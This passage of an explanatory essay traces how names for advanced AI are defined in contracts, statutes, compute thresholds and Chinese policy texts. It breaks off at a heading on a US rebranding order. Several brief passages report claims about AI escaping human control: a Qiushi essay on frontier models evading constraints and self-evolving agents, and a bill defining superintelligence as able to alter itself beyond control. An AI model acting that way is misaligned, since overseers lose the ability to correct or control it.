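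The terms that companies coined seem to have had little success elsewhere. The OpenAI and Anthropic staff who argued in public that autumn wrote about "AGI" and "superintelligence", without Meta's or Microsoft's adjectives. Suleyman dropped "artificial capable intelligence" when he changed companies. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has had more influence, but the economists who borrowed it applied it to "transformative AI". People widely describe AI's abilities as "jagged", but they did so before Pichai. Companies have an obvious reason not to adopt a rival's slogan, but any of them can use "superintelligence" because nobody owns it.

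On 30 November, Altman and Brockman used the shared word, "superintelligence", in a proposal to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on AI with the right goals, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

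The proposal treats superintelligence as a matter of degree, whereas Bostrom's definition sets a threshold, though a blurred one. Altman and Brockman ask how far past people a system may go, so they need a scale. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

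Laboratories could agree on a perplexity limit without agreeing on what "superintelligence" means, provided they measured it on the same text. But the principle concerns ability relative to people, which perplexity doesn't measure directly. Even language models that are much worse than people at other things already predict text better than people do. Someone would still have to determine which score corresponds to which degree of superiority in planning or persuasion, for example.

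*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on the same day calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei's main worry was AI that builds better versions of itself without human involvement. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Because this rule depends on a date and an activity, nobody has to decide whether the model is superintelligent. Altman and Brockman's limits have no numbers yet. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on their post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

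## Names with legal force: contracts, statutes and proposed bans

Altman and Brockman can propose limits on superintelligence without giving numbers because nobody has to obey those limits yet. People applying a contract or statute have to decide on a particular day whether its terms are met, and the party that loses will look for another reading of the words. Companies and lawmakers who put names for advanced AI into binding texts have mostly ended up relying on something easier to check, such as a sum of money, a date or a count of arithmetic operations.

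### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that "pre-AGI" meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI might one day pay its investors their capped return, say "bye", and go back to running the company for humanity.

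The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording, but with "systems" in the plural. Read literally, the contract required one system that could do most valuable work, while a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter. The difference may be only a drafter's habit, but lawyers could still dispute it.

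Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that this gave OpenAI possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, worried about a premature declaration. Small changes in wording can make the definition of AGI easier to meet. Fortune's paraphrase describes a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which leaves out physical work and requires only that the system match a human. Either change could let a system qualify as AGI years earlier.

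The companies had already tried to make the definition more concrete. In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the definition based on valuable work, so a system had to meet both.

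The figure is the amount OpenAI would owe its early investors under the cap on their returns, not a measure of intelligence. The condition therefore kept OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before its technology could earn enough to pay those investors. This makes sense as a commercial safeguard, but as a test of AGI it has the same weakness as Mustafa Suleyman's million-dollar test, since profit depends on competitors as well as on what a system can do. Halden, the imaginary program that only designs catalysts, might meet the condition by earning $100 billion from fertiliser makers.

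The test was also harder to apply than it looks, because the reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profits. Accountants can measure profits, but someone would have had to forecast that ability. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify who the experts would be or what evidence they would consider. In a joint statement the following February, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition had not changed. The panel would therefore have had to interpret "most economically valuable work" itself, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

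Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's leaders seemed to believe that AGI would arrive at an identifiable moment. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder. A month later OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected a sudden transformation, and that the first AGI would be "just one point" in a series of ever more useful systems. If that is right, the panel's job was to choose a date within a gradual progression.

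On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced AGI in their contract, mostly with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms without mentioning AGI.

| What was at stake | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |
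| Cloud companies that could offer OpenAI's models to developers | only Microsoft, until AGI | any |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | allowed, with limits on computation if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI | not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer affected the agreement, which supports this inference. GeekWire cites a report that the payments total $38 billion.

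It is easier to agree that 2030 has ended than that AGI has arrived, because any definition of AGI is open to dispute. But fixed dates do not serve the purpose of the original clause, which was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of an investor's hands whenever it arrived. Microsoft now keeps its licence through 2032 even if OpenAI builds something far beyond AGI before then.

### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

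Legislators wanted to regulate AI systems that already existed. The term "AGI" didn't suit this purpose because most people thought these systems fell short of it. One of the terms legislators tried instead was "foundation model", which came from Stanford University.

In August 2021 Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and more than a hundred colleagues published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which used "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text in general, and developers could then turn it into a chatbot or a tool for summarising contracts. "Language model" was too narrow because some of these models handled images, and "pretrained model" described a technique without conveying its importance to outsiders. A foundation is unfinished by itself, and the Stanford researchers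 wanted the name to warn that a fault in the model affects everything built on it.

Some of their colleagues took the name as a boast instead. At a workshop to launch the report, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models castles in the air, with no foundation whatsoever, because they learned language without any experience of the physical world. Both readings are possible because "foundation" can mean what other things are built on or what makes them secure.

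The European Commission proposed its AI Act four months before the Stanford report. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A model like GPT-3 has no single intended use, and the two bodies that had to approve the law added different terms to cover this case. The Council, which represents national governments, used "general purpose AI system" in December 2022. The European Parliament preferred "foundation model" in June 2023 and gave the developers of such models separate duties.

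That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a compromise in December. They used the term "general-purpose AI model", taking "general-purpose" from the Council's term and "model" from the Parliament's.

The final Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Stanford's definition is based on how developers train a model and what others can build from it, while the Act's is based on what the model can do. Halden could never qualify under the Act, however much data its makers used.

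The Act also does not require anyone to establish whether a general-purpose model is as good as a skilled adult. The model only has to be competent at many tasks. Toner jokes that after ChatGPT appeared, people did not drop "AGI" but coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence", "which is obviously a totally different thing". The two terms do mean nearly the same thing in ordinary use, but the legal distinction is useful because it lets European officials regulate a chatbot as general-purpose without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

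"Significant" and "wide" still need interpreting. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission offered the rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", including tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of serious incidents. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard changes as new models are released, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

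### "Frontier AI" and a fixed line in California

"Frontier AI" also describes a position relative to other systems, and it spread quickly in 2023. In July, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues used it in *Frontier AI Regulation* for highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, a definition that no existing model could meet if taken literally.

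The British government also adopted the term, and by September it had renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April, the Frontier AI Taskforce. At its Bletchley Park summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, which they described as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrow AI with harmful capabilities. This description was broad enough for the United States and China to both sign, and the declaration imposed no duties on any company.

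A declaration can use "frontier" for a category that shifts as models advance, but a company that might be fined needs to know whether its model is covered, so California set a fixed threshold. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of "distinctive tasks". This wording is nearly the same as the European Parliament's 2023 definition, which Europe later dropped.

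The Act requires developers of frontier models to publish information about them and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A financial threshold is suitable here because it measures whether a company can afford to comply, rather than how capable its model is.

Because the threshold is fixed, "frontier" loses its ordinary meaning. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations will still be a frontier model under California law when it is ten years old, even if nobody uses it by then.

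### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers use training computation as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because computation is much easier to measure. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists. Inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips a company used and how long they ran. A high threshold also spares students and small firms, because 10^25 operations, the figure the EU chose, cost tens of millions of dollars at the time.

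The usual estimate for a language model is simple:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the number of operations used in training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

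Meta released two models in July 2024 that fall on different sides of the European line. The larger, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller, Llama 3.1 70B, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

EU law presumes that the larger model carries systemic risk but makes no such presumption about the smaller one. California law classifies neither as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train the larger model on about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as it used, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

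Five months later Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, the same size as the smaller model, and said it performed about as well on text as the 405-billion-parameter one. If so, by December a model below the European threshold could match the text performance of the July model above it.

This happens because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations would need about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, after three halvings.

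A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training. When the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, GPT-4 was among the very few models thought to exceed it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer remarkable while missing new ones that are. It also ignores the computation a model uses after training, when it reasons at length before answering.

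Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for compute thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended them for a more modest purpose, as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The European presumption comes close to that, since officials can include models below the threshold or exempt models above it, and the Commission can change the number. SB 53 has no such exceptions for individual models, though it requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. Frequent changes would keep the threshold accurate but reduce the predictability that made it attractive.

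### Executive Order 14409 and a secret test

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, classifies AI models by ability instead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text in the Federal Register, uses the term "covered frontier model" and leaves the definition to officials. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks, and to set the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

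This test does not depend on computation or breadth of ability, so a small program that could only break into computers might score high enough to be a covered frontier model, while an enormous model that was bad at hacking would not. That is sensible for an order about cybersecurity, and it avoids the problem of efficient models falling below a computation threshold. But it has little to do with what "frontier" meant at Bletchley.

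Because the order's test is secret, a developer has to ask the government for its status, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike. A Californian developer, by contrast, can work out its status with the formula above. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a published list of tasks would help attackers and developers who wanted to train their models for the test.

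The formal consequences are also mild. A developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. It also notes that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies aware of that example might feel some pressure to take part.

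A vague or secret definition does less damage when nobody faces a penalty under it. A ban is the opposite case.

### Could a regulator apply a ban on superintelligence?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

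This is close to Nick Bostrom's definition and has the same gaps. Suppose an improved version of Tern, the imaginary system with no long-term memory, still couldn't remember the previous day but outperformed every human at everything else. One regulator might treat memory as a single exception and decide that the system does "essentially all" tasks. Another might point out that many tasks depend on memory. If the second reading prevailed, a company could stay within the law by deliberately leaving out one ability that it could quickly add later.

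Timing is a worse problem because the signatories want to prohibit *development*, so a regulator would have to act before the system existed and could be tested. The regulator couldn't rely on companies' stated intentions either. A ban on companies that aim at "superintelligence" would cover Meta, whose "personal superintelligence" might be an assistant in a pair of glasses, but miss a company that called the same research "powerful AI". Toner accepts "superintelligence" as a rough label while AI is still far from it, but a prohibition needs a term that is still usable when AI gets close.

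The statement is a few dozen words long and was meant to show that people with very different politics support the same goal, so it would be unfair to judge it as a statute. Legislators could write the detailed rules later, as they did after other broad declarations, but they would have to find a test because the statement doesn't contain one.

The US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had tried to define superintelligence in law a few weeks earlier, in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill describes "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. It would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release and officials to plan for what to do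 if superintelligence appeared, but it would not ban superintelligence outright.

Testers can measure how long a system works alone. "Most domains" doesn't specify which domains count. "Potentially" and "plausibly" together are so permissive that almost any AI agent able to edit its own software might qualify. Under many definitions, a system that only matches people in most domains is AGI. A regulator who applied this wording could classify a system as superintelligent years before it met Bostrom's definition.

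Like California, the senators applied the testing duty to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, rather than making it depend on that judgement. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals in Congress that also concern testing models, not banning them, including a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026.

Researchers at MIRI, an organisation that wants a prohibition, almost entirely avoided defining superintelligence in their draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations anywhere in the world. Inspectors could enforce that limit by monitoring chips, without deciding whether a system was superintelligent. The limit would also rule out training many systems that are not superintelligent. Llama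 3.1 70B, an ordinary chatbot model from 2024, took about six times the permitted computation to train. Because better methods would let developers do more below the limit each year, the draft also restricts some kinds of AI research.

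## How the terms translate, especially into Chinese

Names for advanced AI are harder to translate than numerical limits. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and China's leaders have used it without explaining which they meant. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which inspectors in Beijing and Washington could apply without arguing about words.

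The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is word for word "general artificial intelligence". *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means general, universal or in common use, and its second character, *yong*, means "use". English distinguishes AGI from "general-purpose AI", but *tongyong* covers both. A translator of the EU AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models whether or not they match human abilities, could reasonably use the same six characters.

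The phrase seems to have started as a name for AGI. Kuo interviewed William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. They credit the phrase to Pei Wang, and say that Ben Goertzel preferred its word order but avoided it in English because it would be abbreviated GAI. But the phrase is made of everyday words, so an official who had never heard of Wang could have put *tongyong* in front of "AI" to mean AI with many uses.

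The translation affects how Americans see China. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* cites an analyst's view that American planners expect the first country to reach AGI to begin a "100-year dynasty". It describes US limits on chip exports as a way to make China come second. Whether China's leaders are in that race depends on whether they have told officials to pursue AGI or to promote an industry that makes more useful software. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading.

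### The Politburo readout of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Communist Party leaders, met to discuss the economy. The official summary, or readout, contained one sentence about AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted this kind of AI. Each part of the sentence suggests a different policy depending on how 通用人工智能 is translated.

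| Part of the sentence | If it means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| attach importance to its development | pursue a machine that nobody has built yet | help an existing industry to grow |
| create an environment for innovation | support laboratories that might reach AGI | support companies that make and use large models |
| attach importance to preventing risks | prepare for machines that people may be unable to control | deal with false information, data leaks and faulty products |

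Chinese state media translated the phrase in two ways. The news agency Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in both its full English version, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), and its shorter report, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023). The broadcaster CGTN used "general artificial intelligence" in *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023). In the *South China Morning Post*, Jiang and Feng wrote "AGI" and explained it as a more powerful version of current AI.

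Translations of the warning about risk vary even more. In Chinese, the Politburo used the same verb, *zhongshi* ("attach importance to"), for the technology and for preventing its risks. Jiang and Feng translate the second use as "take risk prevention into account". Xinhua's full version has "remaining on high alert against risks", which might lead someone who read only that version to think that AGI had alarmed the Politburo.

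The rest of the paragraph supports the translation "general-purpose AI". The preceding sentence is about electric cars, charging points, energy storage and the power grid. CGTN's translation of that sentence mentions the "development advantages" of new-energy vehicles, so "development" there refers to the growth of an industry that already existed.

At least some investors understood the sentence as industrial policy. The same day, the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities published a note, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) ("What deserves attention in the Politburo meeting?"), which put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase and defined it as machines that think like people and, like people, serve many purposes. This definition combines the two meanings. The broker then recommended watching seven markets, none of which requires a machine that can do everything a person can: smart cars, homes, appliances,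 buildings, healthcare, care for the elderly and education.

Heide quotes the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defined the Politburo's term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The definition doesn't require human-level ability, but it includes autonomy and creativity, which a model doesn't need to count as general-purpose under European law.

Within weeks, Beijing's city government published two plans for carrying out the new policy. They mostly concerned large models like the one behind ChatGPT. The city would pool computing power with Alibaba's cloud company, start a data partnership with nine members, and have regulators assess models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. The plans also supported research on other routes to general AI and on "intent alignment", which means getting AI to do what people intend. American companies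 pursuing AGI also worked on alignment, so the support for alignment research fits either translation.

"General-purpose AI" is probably the better translation of the term in the 2023 readout, judging by the surrounding sentences and what Beijing did next. The officials may not have felt a need to choose between the two meanings, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was the obvious example of general-purpose AI and many people also saw it as a step towards AGI.

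### What specialists and later documents add

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer thinks the Politburo had serious long-term ambitions for AGI, because it wanted to build an "innovation ecosystem" around the technology. The Skeptic replies that the leaders may have been thinking mostly of large language models, which ChatGPT had just made famous.

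People at CSET have supported both translations. Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets. This is good evidence that many Chinese writers consider the terms equivalent, but weaker evidence of what they mean by either, as the broker's note shows.

The translator of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview that CSET published in English, prefers "general purpose AI" to "AGI", explaining in a note that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition, "as AGI implies". But AGI doesn't have to resemble human cognition, and didn't under Mark Gubrud's original definition. A clearer difference is that AGI usually implies roughly human-level ability, whereas general-purpose AI does not.

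Specialists also disagree about whether China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of building AGI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* treats the plan as announcing that goal. Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity points out that the plan used the phrase once in passing, in a line about research on mathematical models and theories. That context fits AGI better than a consumer product, but the line is weak evidence of a national goal.

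The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes a broader case, citing local programmes that began in 2020, Shanghai's classification of AGI into subfields by April 2025, and Xi Jinping's call that month for the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. However, Helen Toner noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the readout of Xi's session did not mention general-purpose AI, AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown article also finds "AGI-linked targets" in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, while High Capacity finds no direct reference to AGI in it.

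Both observations about the AI+ plan can be correct, because the Jamestown article counts policies that could lead to AGI even when officials do not name it. The article argues that wider use of AI funds advanced research, which gives China technology it controls. That may describe what some officials want, but it is an inference about strategy that more accurate translation could neither confirm nor refute.

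China's five-year plan of March 2026 is harder to read as referring only to general-purpose AI. Under the plan, China is to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and to "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Companies had been selling general-purpose models for years by then, so there was less need to explore how to develop them. The wording suits a goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, though officials also talk of exploring ways to develop existing industries.

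A forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, shows how much readers can infer from one translation. The original poster read the phrase as AGI and was puzzled that a 140-page document gave less than half a sentence to "the most important invention in the history of mankind". A commenter then explained the other possible translation, which makes the brief mention much less surprising, and the reply was that this "certainly changes things". A later comment pointed out that a five-year plan still matters more than the 2017 document, because it commits state resources and usually affects which provincial leaders are promoted.

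### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院) kept the Chinese word order in its English name. The Chinese name contains the phrase from the Politburo readout, and "general artificial intelligence" preserves the ambiguity. The institute abbreviates its name to BIGAI, which English speakers can read as "big AI".

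Its head, Song-Chun Zhu, uses the term for a system that must do much more than a chatbot. In Yuan's interview, Zhu says general AI must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks rather than a list fixed in advance. It must also notice for itself what needs doing, as a helpful guest might start clearing the table, and make decisions based on its own values instead of passively following data. Zhu considers it a misconception that large models, large amounts of data and sufficient computing power are enough to produce general AI.

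Zhu also introduced the Tong Test, which assesses both abilities and values and is inspired by tests of infant development. He said that general AI should represent the world in ways equivalent to those of humans. The translator's preference for "general purpose AI" may reflect what most Chinese writers mean, but it fits this interview particularly badly because Zhu clearly wants AI that resembles human cognition.

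### "AGI" in Chinese business

Chinese companies can avoid the translation problem by using English abbreviations such as AGI. According to The Economist, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI the company's mission and thought in 2025 that it might be two years away. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC News report on the technology company Alibaba, which had publicly embraced both AGI and artificial superintelligence.

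The English abbreviation "AGI" has no agreed definition. Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Z.ai, describes building a "brain" that can use language and understand images, then giving it hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* presents this as one of several Chinese approaches. Zhang's description includes physical action, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition of AGI.

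The letters are also good for marketing. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify which meaning of AGI and which people in China they are asking about.

Chinese companies' enthusiasm for AGI doesn't show what the Politburo meant by *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Founders who write "AGI" may be addressing investors or engineers who follow American laboratories, while officials who use the Chinese term in an economic readout are instructing ministries and provinces.

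### The wording of the *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning about advanced AI that did not use the disputed phrase at all. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), used other terms:

- 前沿模型 (*qianyan moxing*), "frontier models", which the essay describes as already showing signs of escaping human constraints;
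- 高阶自主智能体 (*gaojie zizhu zhinengti*), "advanced autonomous agents", which show signs of continually evolving by themselves;
- 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), "intelligence explosion", during which AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect;
- 通用颠覆性技术 (*tongyong dianfuxing jishu*), "general-purpose disruptive technology", a description of AI as a whole.

"AGI" and the usual Chinese word for "superintelligence" do not appear either. In the description of AI as a technology, *tongyong* clearly means "general-purpose", since a technology can have many uses but can't have human-level ability. This shows that "general-purpose" is a natural meaning of *tongyong* in official Chinese, but not that the word always means this before "artificial intelligence".

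"Intelligence explosion" is a disputed translation. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". The Chinese word *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, so the essay might only mean a period of very rapid progress. "Explosion" fits better, because the essay has already described agents that keep evolving by themselves and then warns that AI's goals may change during the process. This is close to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

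Even in the weaker translation, the sentence still contains the main warning, about major risks that could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the policy researcher Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so the wording was probably not an oversight.

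The essay doesn't explain why it avoids *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Economist reported that *Qiushi* had described AGI as a useful tool in 2025, so the journal had no general objection to the subject. The choice makes the warning easier to translate, because readers can tell which models are at the frontier without deciding whether any has reached AGI.

Translators still have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, which means both. "Safety" suits the warning about human survival, but "security" is the only sensible choice where the essay criticises countries for stretching national *anquan* to cover AI. The essay calls on governments to keep AI under human control, but it does not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

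## Renaming by government order: "Super Intelligence" in the United States

Since September 2026, translators of American government documents have had a problem much like the one with *tongyong*. The US government now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) for everything that US law defines as artificial intelligence, while most researchers still use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human level. In English, the terms differ only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same. Chinese has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words, so a literal translator would write 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) for both.

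### From a complaint to an order

Donald Trump objected to the word "artificial" long before he chose a replacement. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump launched his administration's AI plan and asked for a new name because, he said, the technology was "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws.

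Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He said all US government documents would use "super" instead from then on, and he hoped other countries would do the same.

The first instruction went out the same day in an email titled "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). In it, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told staff to replace every reference to "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents and positions. The email went to the bureau in charge of US missions to the UN and other international bodies, and it was not clear whether the rest of the State Department would follow. On 23 September,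 American representatives used the new term at a Security Council meeting on AI, where technology executives urged the Council to rein in the technology.

Trump also asked his followers to vote on the name, but accounts differ. Hendrix dates a poll on Truth Social, Trump's social network, to 19 September, with "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" among the options. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a choice between "super" and "superior" on the same network after the UN speech. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. A third account puts the poll on X. Most likely, Trump held two polls on Truth Social, one before the speech and one after it. If so, those who voted for "super" were approving a name that he had already announced and diplomats were already using. The voters were also followers of the president's account, so the result is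 poor evidence of what Americans generally wanted.

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which extended the change to the whole executive branch. He posted two pages signed by him and six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc takes these pages to be part of the order. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the executives signed a separate accord, which is more plausible because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at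 the same event.

### What the order requires

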